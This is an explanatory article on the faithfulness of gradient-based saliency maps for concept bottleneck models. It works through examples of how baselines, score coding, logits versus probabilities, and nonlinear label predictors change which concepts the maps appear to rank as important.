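# Do gradient saliency maps show which concepts drive a concept bottleneck model's prediction?

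## Concept bottlenecks, gradient maps and what "faithful" means

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first scores an input, such as a photograph, on a list of concepts that people have names for, and then predicts a label from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "black wing" and "yellow belly" before it outputs a species. A user can read the scores, and may also want to know which of them the prediction depended on. A concept saliency map is one way to find out. It gives each concept an importance number computed from gradients, the rates at which the model's output changes as each score changes. How much a user can conclude from such a map depends on what goes into the scores, the formula for the importance numbers, and what it means to call a map "faithful".

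### The two steps of the model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and standard form. The model is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where the concept predictor *g* turns an input *x* into concept scores *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the label predictor *f* turns those scores into the prediction. Systems that recognised faces and animals through named attributes already worked this way in 2009, before ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. To build a modern version, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match the human annotations of its concept.

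Their first example is bird identification on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. For a photograph of an American goldfinch, *g* should give "black wing" a high score and "red wing" a low one. The label predictor here is a single linear layer. Each species has one weight per concept and a constant *b*, and the species' score is the weighted sum

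*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₁₁₂*c*₁₁₂ + *b*.

A score of this kind, before its conversion into a probability, is a logit. The model predicts the species with the highest one.

The other example is knee X-rays. From each image, *g* estimates ten graded concepts that radiologists use, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification, and *f* turns these ten numbers into a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis. Here *f* is a small multilayer perceptron, a network with three layers of weighted sums separated by nonlinear functions. No single weight connects "bone spurs" with severity, because the effect of a bone spur can depend on how narrow the joint is. A map can therefore be more useful here than in the bird model, where the weights can be read directly and the usual maps are simple functions of them. However, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues,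 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, found that linear layers are "by far" the most popular choice of label predictor and that multilayer perceptrons are the usual fallback when a linear layer is too weak.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. An independent CBM trains *g* to match the annotated concepts and, separately, trains *f* on the annotations themselves. The parts meet only at test time, when *f* has to work with *g*'s predictions. A sequential CBM trains *g* in the same way and then trains *f* on the scores that *g* predicts. A joint CBM trains both parts at once to minimise

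label loss + *λ* × concept loss,

where *λ* sets the price of departing from the annotations. As *λ* approaches zero the model turns into an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; as *λ* grows very large it approaches the sequential model.

On the bird dataset, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. An ordinary network with no concept training had an error of 17.5%. Koh and colleagues link the joint model's advantage to its freedom to adjust the concepts to better predict the label. That freedom also makes the model harder to interpret, because a concept score adjusted this way may no longer represent only the concept it is named after.

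A concept score can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, meaning a probability or an unbounded value such as a logit. In the bird experiments, the independent *f* trained on hard annotations, while the sequential and joint versions took logits. When Koh and colleagues gave the joint model's *f* probabilities instead of logits, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

This choice changes the map. Suppose *g* is confident that a bird has no red belly, and a linear *f* gives "red belly" a weight of 2 for some species. If the concept is passed as a hard score, it is 0 and adds nothing to the species' logit. If it is passed as a logit of −4 (a probability of about 2%), it adds −8. A hard 0 means that the concept is absent, whereas a logit of 0 means that its probability is one half. Knab and colleagues point out that many CBMs use zero for weak evidence, definite absence and missing information alike.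 Using zero to mean "no information" about a concept is therefore an assumption.

### Gradient maps of the label predictor

Gradient saliency maps are best known from image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a map that highlights the areas of a given image that count toward a given class. The method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. The same calculation works with concepts in place of pixels. Applied to *f* alone, it gives one number per concept for one chosen output, such as the goldfinch logit or the severity grade. The result is a bar chart with 112 bars for the bird model and ten for the knee model.

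A CBM also allows maps over pixels, which explain a different step. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed both kinds in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They used maps of *f* to check, for instance, whether a black wing counts toward "American goldfinch", and maps of *g* to check where in the photograph a concept lies. A heat map of *g* might show that the "wing colour" score responds to the whole bird, but not whether *f* gives that score any weight.

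Five formulas are in common use. In the table, *c* is the row of actual scores, *cⱼ* is the score of concept *j*, and *c′* is the baseline, a reference row of scores that stands for "no information".

| Map | Number for concept *j* | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂*f*/∂*cⱼ* | How fast the output changes when the score of *j* moves by a tiny amount |
| Gradient times input | *cⱼ* × ∂*f*/∂*cⱼ* | A straight-line estimate of what the output would lose if the score of *j* went to zero |
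| Integrated gradients (IG) | (*cⱼ* − *c′ⱼ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*c′* + α(*c* − *c′*))/∂*cⱼ* dα | The share of *j* in the total change of the output between the baseline and the actual scores |
| SmoothGrad | (1/*n*) × Σ ∂*f*(*c* + noise)/∂*cⱼ*, summed over *n* random draws | The average gradient in a neighbourhood of the actual scores |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | *Rⱼ* = Σₘ (*zⱼₘ* / *zₘ*) × *Rₘ*, applied layer by layer | The part of the output that reaches *j* when every unit passes its share back in proportion to what it received |

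For small enough changes, the plain gradient is right by definition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe it as a local approximation because, close to the actual scores, *f* behaves like a linear function whose coefficients are the gradients. Farther away, *f* may behave quite differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input, *f*(*c*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *c*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As *c* goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at *c* = 1. The gradient at *c* = 2 is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, which means both maps would give no credit to the only input.

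Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to fix this. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual scores and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. With several concepts, the IG values always add up to *f*(*c*) − *f*(*c′*), a property called completeness. However, the user has to choose a baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. For birds, the obvious choice is a hard zero for every concept, but that describes a bird with no wing colour and no beak of any shape.

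*SmoothGrad* (2017), also originally a method for images, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. A slightly noisy photograph still shows the same bird, but noisy copies of hard concept scores have no comparable interpretation. A copy may hold 0.9 or −0.1 for "black wing", values that never occur in the annotations used to train an independent *f*.

LRP works backwards through the layers of *f*, starting with the output value as the relevance *R* of the output unit. It divides each unit *m*'s relevance among the units that feed into it. Unit *j*'s share is *zⱼₘ*/*zₘ*, where *zⱼₘ* is the weighted input from *j* to *m* and *zₘ* is the total input to *m*, including its constant term. If a hidden unit with relevance 2 and no constant term gets an input of 3 from "bone spurs" and 1 from "calcification", LRP assigns 1.5 to the former and 0.5 to the latter. The common ε-version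 adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this version is equivalent to gradient times input when every nonlinearity in the network is a ReLU. For a label predictor with only ReLU nonlinearities, the two maps therefore match by construction, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

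### A definition of faithfulness

Papers on saliency maps commonly call a map faithful when it reflects how the model decides. Wang and colleagues, for example, report a definition of faithfulness as the extent to which explanations accurately reflect the internal decision-making process. However, nobody has a separate record of that process to compare the map with.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that one can test. They wrote it for language models with a built-in concept layer, but it carries over to a CBM without difficulty. A map is faithful with respect to three things that the user has to state: a model, a family of interventions (changes to the model's inputs or internal values), and a tolerance ξ. It must then meet two conditions. Agreement requires that the numbers in the map predict the effect of each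 intervention before anyone runs the altered model:

|actual change in output − predicted change in output| ≤ ξ.

Validity requires interventions of a kind that the model's training covered. Other interventions may make the altered model produce an arbitrary output, and whether a map predicts that output should not count for or against the map.

The definition has to include the family of interventions because maps can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) demonstrates this with the function *f*(*c*₁, *c*₂) = *c*₁ × *c*₂. If *c*₁ is "black wing" and *c*₂ is "yellow belly", the function could be a species score that is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. For a bird with both features, gradient times input gives each concept 1. IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives each concept ½. With the baseline (1, 0), where the black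 wing is already present, IG gives the wing 0 and the belly 1.

We can then remove one or both concepts and compare the drop in the score with the drop each map predicts. When both are removed, the predicted drop is the sum of the map's values for the two concepts.

| Change | Actual drop | Gradient times input | IG from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one concept to 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Set both concepts to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

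With a tolerance of 0.1, gradient times input is faithful to single removals but not to the double one. IG does the reverse. A claim that either map is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes it covers.

For a CBM, the most natural change is to switch one concept between absent and present while holding the others fixed. The resulting difference in the output is the concept's flip effect. Madsen and colleagues object that gradients measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, while people usually care about removing a feature or changing it substantially. A flip is a large step, from one end of the scale to the other, so the gradient approximates its effect well only if *f* is close to linear over the whole step. A user who receives a finished model may have no way of knowing whether *f* is.

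Experiments often use two other changes, concept removal and concept intervention. Removal replaces a score with a neutral value, such as zero or the mean. Intervention replaces a predicted score with a chosen value, usually the true one. For example, a radiologist might correct the bone spur score when an image artefact was scored as a spur. When *f* takes logits, "yes" and "no" have no obvious numerical values, so Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

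All these changes take place inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which they suppose is strongly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. If a model relies heavily on its "swelling" score, a faithful map would give that score a large number, even though reducing the swelling itself would not affect the arthritis.

Validity is harder to satisfy in a CBM than it looks. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy bird annotations by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. All training birds of a species then share one row of concepts, and an independent *f* trains on at most 200 different rows. Switching off "black wing" for a crow without changing anything else may produce a bird with wings of no colour, a row that appears nowhere in the training data. This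 perhaps matters little for a linear *f*, since the arithmetic is the same everywhere, but the output of a multilayer *f* at such a point is extrapolation.

### Whether *f* uses a score, and what the score means

People usually read a concept saliency map to learn whether *f* uses a coordinate, in the sense that changing its value changes the output, and whether that coordinate represents the concept it is named after. The sentence "the model graded the knee as severe because of bone spurs" is true only if both conditions hold.

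Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness. They treat a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that people read. Causal faithfulness concerns the variable's effect on the output. Semantic faithfulness concerns how well the description fits the variable and how much of the prediction the described variables account for. Their example is a variable described as "sports" that also encodes hidden information about gender. A map can perfectly predict the effect of changing this variable even though the description is incomplete.

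Refining the gradient formulas cannot show whether a coordinate represents the concept it is named after. The label predictor *f* receives a row of numbers, and the concept names exist only in the documentation. If we swap the names "bone spurs" and "calcification" in a trained knee model without changing its weights, every output, gradient and IG value stays the same at each coordinate, so the calculation cannot distinguish the right names from the wrong ones. A map of *f* can at best establish that *f* uses a coordinate. Finding out what the coordinate means requires examining *g* and the data.

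This problem is usually called leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information about the label or other concepts beyond the concept itself. Knab and colleagues list joint and sequential training as possible causes and report that continuous scores are more prone to leakage than discrete ones. A side channel is a separate path that gives *f* information no named concept carries. Some designers add one on purpose when their list of concepts is incomplete. A map over the named concepts omits this information, even if its values for those concepts are accurate.

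Koh and colleagues' three bird models each got about 3% of the concepts wrong, which makes a wholesale mix-up of concept names unlikely. But the scores could still carry information beyond the named concepts, because accuracy on a yes-or-no concept depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Scores of 0.97 and 0.83 both count as a correct "yes" for "black wing", and a jointly trained *g* could encode information about the species in the difference between them for *f* to use.

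## What the mathematics says when the label predictor is linear

Most CBMs use a linear label predictor, which is also the most favourable case for gradient maps. The slope of a logit is the same everywhere, so a straight-line estimate of how a change affects the logit is exact, however large the change. If the maps are still misleading in this case, the cause cannot be curvature in *f*.

### Two maps instead of five

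For a logit *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*, the derivative with respect to *cⱼ* is *wⱼ*, so the plain gradient map is the list of weights. The model's map for "American goldfinch" is therefore the same whether the photograph shows a goldfinch or a crow. SmoothGrad gives the same list because it averages a constant gradient.

The other three formulas also use the concept scores. Gradient times input is *wⱼcⱼ* by definition. In IG, the constant gradient moves outside the integral, which leaves *wⱼ*(*cⱼ* − *c′ⱼ*), or *wⱼcⱼ* when the baseline is zero. LRP also gives *wⱼcⱼ*. If we instead set the score of concept *j* to zero and run *f* again, the logit drops by *wⱼcⱼ*, because no other term contains that score.

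Ancona and colleagues proved that these methods coincide on linear models. They say a map has sensitivity-*n* if its values for any *n* features add up to the drop in output when all *n* are set to zero together. They also proved a converse, that the methods have this property for every *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In one of their tests, a shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative behaved almost linearly, and the methods gave equivalent results. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, includes Shapley values among the methods that coincide on linear models. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature is added to a randomly chosen group of other features. In a linear model that change is the same for every group, so the average is *wⱼcⱼ* too.

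Agreement between IG and gradient times input on a linear bird model therefore checks the code but gives no new information about the model.

The weights and the products *wⱼcⱼ*, usually called contributions, can rank the same concepts in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The weights give the effect of investing another dollar, which is larger for the second investment. The contributions give the amount of the final total that came from each investment. If an investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

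Papers on concept models mostly show contributions. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), for example, multiplies each weight by the strength of its concept in the image and displays the concepts with the largest absolute results. *EviSnap* (2026), which describes a recommender system with a linear output layer, calls such explanations "faithful by construction" because each displayed number is a term in the sum that produces the rating. This is correct for deletions, since deleting a term lowers the rating by exactly the number shown. Deleting a term is equivalent to setting its concept's score to zero, so whether this is the comparison a user has in mind depends on what a score of zero means.

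### Why gradient times input is optimal on concept deletion scores

The best-known theoretical argument for gradient times input on concepts is in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023). They study ordinary image classifiers and extract concepts from the trained network's activations. When the concepts come from the penultimate layer, only one linear layer remains between them and the class logit, so the mathematics is the same as for a CBM with a linear *f*.

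They score an importance map in three ways. In concept deletion, they set concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and record the output after each step. If the map is good, the output falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Concept insertion starts with every concept at zero and puts them back, so a larger area is better. For the third score, C-μFidelity, they set random groups of concepts to zero and compute the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the map's values for the group.

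When the remaining layer is linear, gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion and insertion scores (Theorem 3.1) and the best possible C-μFidelity score (Theorem 3.2). Occlusion sets one concept at a time to zero. RISE multiplies the concepts by random masks and averages the output over the masks that leave a given concept intact.

The proof uses the fact that setting a group of concepts to zero lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, whatever the order of removal. Removing the *n* concepts with the largest contributions therefore lowers the logit as much as *n* removals can. Sorting by contribution achieves this for every *n*, so no other order gives a lower curve at any point. Fel and colleagues present this argument using matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics that describes when taking the best available item at each step gives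 the best overall result. For C-μFidelity, the predicted and actual drops both equal the sum of the removed concepts' contributions, so their correlation is 1.

RISE gives each concept a value equal to half its contribution plus a constant that is the same for all concepts. This leaves the ranking unchanged, and also the correlation when all groups have the same size. The paper's appendix also has a factor of one half in its formula for IG. This factor is a mistake, since the gradient of a linear function is constant along the path, but it doesn't affect the theorems because halving every value changes neither the ranking nor the correlation.

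The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are not among the optimal methods. With hard scores, an absent concept may have the largest weight and so rank first in the gradient map, even though setting its score to zero doesn't change the prediction, because the score is already zero.

Other researchers rely on these theorems when they choose a map. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a text classifier's outputs from concept explanations. It split the classifiers at the penultimate layer and used gradient times input because Theorem 3.2 shows that this map is optimal there. But that result depends on how the scores represent an absent concept. All three set a removed concept to zero, and gradient times input measures every contribution from zero. On a linear function, this shared baseline is enough to guarantee a perfect result. If another value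 represents absence, a different map is optimal.

### The same function in another coding

Suppose the goldfinch logit depends on three hard concepts. "Yellow belly" has weight 2, "red wing" has weight −1.5, "black wing" has weight 0.5, and the constant is zero. A photograph shows a bird with a yellow belly and black wings with no red on them. The concept scores are (1, 0, 1), so the logit is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Gradient times input gives (2, 0, 0.5).

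Now suppose that another programmer stores an absent concept as −1 instead of 0. The new score is *t* = 2*c* − 1. Substituting *c* = (*t* + 1)/2 into the old formula gives

*t*₁ − 0.75*t*₂ + 0.25*t*₃ + 0.5.

The photograph's scores are now (1, −1, 1), and its logit is 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.5, which is still 2.5. The two formulas give the same logit for all eight combinations of the three concepts, so no experiment on birds could distinguish the programs, but their saliency maps differ.

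| Concept | In the photograph | Gradient times input, 0/1 coding | Gradient times input, −1/+1 coding | Flip effect, absent to present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | present | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Red wing | absent | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Black wing | present | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |

The absent red wing moves from zero in the 0/1 map to second place in the −1/+1 map. The flip effects, whose sizes are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, are the same under both codings because they compare "absent" with "present" whatever numbers stand for the two. The 0/1 map matches the flip effects of the two concepts that are present but misses the absent one. In the −1/+1 map, each concept's value is half the size of its flip effect, so the map ranks all three correctly by size. This holds for any linear *f*, because in the −1/+1 coding each weight is half a flip effect and the score affects only the sign.

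The maps disagree because zero means different things in the two codings. In the first, it means the concept is absent. In the second, it is halfway between absent and present, which corresponds to ½ in the first. The programmer therefore changed the baseline unintentionally by changing the coding. In the 0/1 coding with a baseline of (½, ½, ½), IG gives (1, 0.75, 0.25), which is the second map.

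Recoding changes a concept score *c* to *sc* + *m*, where *s* stretches the scale and *m* shifts it. To keep the function the same, the weight must change from *w* to *w*/*s*. The plain gradient equals this weight, so it changes with the stretch but not the shift. Gradient times input changes with the shift but not the stretch, which cancels in the product. If the user recodes the baseline along with the scores, IG gives (*w*/*s*) × *s*(*c* − *c′*) = *w*(*c* − *c′*), so neither the stretch nor the shift affects it.

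Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues raised the shift as a general objection to saliency maps in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They built two versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, the other from −1 to 0, and adjusted biases in the first layer cancel the difference. The networks have the same weights and outputs, and both reach 98.3% accuracy. Their plain gradients are also identical, but gradient times input and zero-baseline IG give different maps. With a black image as the baseline, IG gave the same maps for both networks, because black is the lowest value in the data and shifts with them. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead, a uniform baseline could not match the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. The equivalent in a CBM would be to store wing colours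 as 0/1 and beak shapes as −1/+1. The user would then have to recode the baseline concept by concept.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a method is unreliable if its map changes when the model's behaviour does not. Sarpong and Commey's reasoning implies that both maps can be right, each for its own baseline. This seems the better view for concepts, because a user can describe one baseline as a bird with none of the listed features and the other as a bird for which every feature is undecided. The objection still applies to anyone who reads the bars without knowing how the software stores "absent". Sarpong and Commey also list an axiom called missingness, under which a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero. A map that uses "all absent" as its baseline therefore gives every absent feature zero, even though bird identification often depends on absence.

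The choice of baseline can change an explanation substantially. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) trains a CBM with a linear *f* on CUB and explains its predictions by multiplying each weight by the difference between the concept's probability and its average over the training images. For a photograph that the model identified as a rose-breasted grosbeak with 83% probability, five of the eight largest contributions came from concepts that were less likely than average. The top two were "NOT solid belly pattern" and "NOT solid breast pattern", and both patterns had a probability of 0.00. If contributions were measured from zero instead, these two would almost disappear. "Black bill", with a probability of 0.20, would change sign. Its below-average probability counts in favour of the grosbeak, so its weight must be negative, and measured from zero it would count slightly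 against.

Some models use the average as their baseline even though their formula doesn't show it. The classifier in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) takes standardised concept scores, which are shifted to an average of zero and divided by their spread. Each concept's contribution is still its weight times its score, but a score of zero now means that the concept is at its average.

The choice can completely reverse a ranking. In the goldfinch example with 0/1 coding, 90% of the training birds might have a yellow belly, 60% a red wing and 10% a black wing. Measured from these averages, the contributions to the logit are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the yellow belly, −1.5 × −0.6 = 0.9 for the red wing and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the black wing. This ranking is the exact reverse of the one from gradient times input. In a deletion test that replaced each score with its average, the map that Fel and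 colleagues proved optimal would produce the worst possible curve.

If the user cares about flips, the matching baseline is the opposite of the actual scores, here (0, 1, 0). IG then gives (2, 1.5, 0.5), where each value is how much the logit would fall from flipping that concept alone. Because *f* is linear, the fall from several flips is the sum of their individual values.

### One logit or a difference between two

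So far the output has been the logit of a single species. The softmax function turns the logits of all the species into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies every result by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything. They conclude that the gradient of an individual logit is meaningless on its own. In a CBM with a linear *f*, the equivalent is adding the same row of numbers to the weights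 of every species.

Suppose the only alternative to the goldfinch is a yellow warbler with weights (2, −1.5, −1). We can subtract 2 from the "yellow belly" weight of both species and compare.

| Weights | Yellow belly | Red wing | Black wing | Logit for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Warbler | 2 | −1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Goldfinch after the change | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
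| Warbler after the change | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Goldfinch minus warbler, before and after | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The probability of a goldfinch is 82% in both versions. Gradient times input on the goldfinch logit gives the yellow belly by far the highest score in the first version and zero in the second. Measuring flips instead of gradients has the same problem, because the effect of flipping the yellow belly on that logit falls from 2 to 0. The difference between the goldfinch and warbler logits is the same in both versions, because anything added to both logits cancels. This difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two species, which the model's probabilities fully determine. In this example, the black wing is the only concept that affects those odds.

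This problem can arise in real networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a change to the image classifier VGG19 that made its logits depend strongly on one corner of an internal layer without changing its probabilities. Heat maps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could in principle produce networks that differ in this way without any tampering.

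If a linear *f* is trained without deliberate manipulation, the arbitrary part is probably small. Under the usual classification loss, the update to a concept's weight for each class is proportional to the predicted probability minus the true label. The predicted probabilities and the true labels each add up to 1 across the classes, so the updates add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves a concept's average weight across classes at its random starting value, which is usually close to zero. A penalty on large weights also discourages a large average. But the problem in the first two rows of the table would remain even with no arbitrary part. A yellow belly is good evidence for both birds, so it gets a long bar in the map of either logit even though it doesn't affect the choice between them.

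The gradient of the log-probability is another remedy. For a given class, it equals that class's weights minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights. In the example, it is about 0.27 for the black wing and zero for the other two concepts. Shared terms cancel here too, but the map now varies with the input and shrinks towards zero as the probability of the class approaches 1. A logit difference remains linear, so everything that holds for a single linear logit also holds for it. With 200 species, however, the user has to choose a class to compare against, and the natural choice is the second most probable one.

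The choice of output also matters for the optimality theorems, which cover only the logit of one class. The best removal order for the logit can differ from the best order for the probability, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that removal tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit. In the example, a deletion test guided by the goldfinch map removes the yellow belly first, and the probability of a goldfinch stays at 82%. Removing the black wing first would lower it to 50%.

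The same caution applies to language models with a concept layer. Madsen and colleagues split each output token's logit exactly into one term per concept and a remainder, then rank the concepts by the sum of their terms over a passage. A concept that raised the logits of all tokens equally would rank high but would not affect which token the model produces. Models with a single numerical output, such as the rating in *EviSnap*, do not have this problem, though their concept contributions still depend on the baseline.

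### What the weights show directly

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues designed their model so that people could read its weights. They train the final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 per class. Their model for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, has 4,505 concepts and classifies 72% of test images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary network it builds on. To show how the model distinguishes an orange from a lemon, they draw the weights of both classes side by side, without a saliency method. They stress that these explanations are not approximations, as many explanations of ordinary networks are.

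The flip effect of any concept in such a table is its weight multiplied by the distance between the values for "absent" and "present". This effect is the same for every input, and the effects of several flips add up. Subtracting one class's row from another's shows what separates the two classes. The table also shows what it would take to overturn a prediction. The goldfinch leads the warbler by 1.5, and changing the black wing to "absent" would reduce that lead by 1.5, producing a tie.

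Comparing the sizes of two weights requires more care, because a weight depends on the unit of its score. For example, standardising hard concepts divides each score by its standard deviation. A concept present in half of the images has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it moves its standardised score by 2. A concept present in 1% of the images has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so flipping it moves its score by about 10. If both have the same weight, flipping the rare concept has about five times the effect, although the gradient map shows them as bars of equal length.

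Concepts can also be correlated. Park notes that birds with a black crown usually have a black throat as well. If the two always occurred together in the training data, crown and throat weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 would give the same prediction for every training bird, and only the details of training would determine which weights the model learned. Each model's map would be correct, but the maps would differ on whether the crown matters. Changing the crown score by 1 while keeping the throat score fixed would change the logit by 2 in the first model, by 1 in the second and not at all in the third.

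## What the mathematics says when the label predictor is nonlinear

With a linear *f*, one list of weights gives the effect of every change to the concept scores. No such list exists when the effect of one concept depends on another. *Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a CBM designed to have this dependence. Its label predictor receives combinations of pairs of concepts as well as the concepts themselves, because the designers expected the interactions to improve the predictions. A multilayer perceptron can learn interactions without anyone specifying them. Its gradient can give the wrong effect for a large change or for several changes made together.

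### AND, OR and XOR

Suppose a knee model has two hard concepts, a bone spur on the inner side of the joint (*c*₁) and one on the outer side (*c*₂). The simplest interactions are:

- AND, which is 1 if both sides have a spur: *c*₁*c*₂
- OR, which is 1 if at least one side has a spur: *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *c*₁*c*₂
- XOR, which is 1 if exactly one side has a spur, so that the knee is asymmetric: *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*c*₁*c*₂

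For a knee with spurs on both sides, the scores are (1, 1). The derivatives with respect to *c*₁ are *c*₂, 1 − *c*₂ and 1 − 2*c*₂, which equal 1, 0 and −1 at this point. On the IG path from (0, 0), both scores equal α, so IG averages α, 1 − α and 1 − 2α as α goes from 0 to 1, which gives ½, ½ and 0. The formulas are symmetric, so *c*₂ gets the same values.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Gradient | IG from (0, 0) | Effect of flipping either spur alone | Effect of flipping both |
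|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The last two columns give the output with the spurs present minus the output after the flip. The gradient matches the single flip in every row because no concept is squared or raised to a higher power in these formulas, so the output is linear in each concept while the other stays fixed. But adding the gradients to predict the double flip gives 2, 0 and −2, while the real effects are 1, 1 and 0.

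In the OR model, the gradient map is blank even though the two spurs together fully determine the output. Either spur alone is enough to produce that output, so removing just one doesn't change it. A user could correctly conclude from the blank map that neither spur was necessary, but not that the spurs were irrelevant.

IG has the opposite problem. In every row, its values add up to the effect of the double flip, as completeness requires, but they don't match the effects of the single flips. For XOR, it gives both spurs zero, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. This happens because the slope is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, so the two halves cancel. IG also gives AND and OR the same map, so a user can't tell from it whether the prediction required both spurs or only one.

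These patterns extend to any number of hard concepts. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension, which turns any table of outputs for 0/1 inputs into a formula of this kind. The formula gives the expected output from the table when each concept is present independently, with probability equal to its score. If every score equals *t*, the derivative for one concept is its expected flip effect when each other concept is present with probability *t*. Averaging this derivative over all *t* from 0 to 1 gives the concept's Shapley value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that the path method behind IG coincides with a Shapley method on multilinear functions. The zeros for XOR are therefore averages over the two orders in which the spurs could appear, since the first spur raises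 the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1.

### Saturation

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as a flattening of the model's output around the input. In the OR formula, the flat region gives the right answer about single flips. A network with the same outputs can be flat where a single flip matters a great deal. Consider a label predictor with one hidden unit,

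*f*(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2*c*₁ − 2*c*₂).

It gives 0 for a knee without spurs and 1 for the other three combinations, as OR does. If only the inner side has a spur, the scores are (1, 0) and the ReLU's input is −1. The hidden unit outputs zero and stays at zero when either score changes slightly, so the gradient is (0, 0). Yet removing the spur changes the output from 1 to 0. The OR formula's gradient at the same point is (1, 0), which correctly shows that removing this spur changes the output and adding one on the other side does not.

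Sundararajan and colleagues based an axiom called sensitivity on this kind of failure. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero value. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the ReLU model, while IG from (0, 0) gives the inner spur its full effect of 1. The axiom doesn't apply to XOR at (1, 1) with that baseline, because two scores differ. With the baseline (0, 1), only the inner spur differs, and IG gives it −1, the correct flip effect. Completeness alone guarantees that result, so a user could get it by running *f* at the two endpoints and subtracting.

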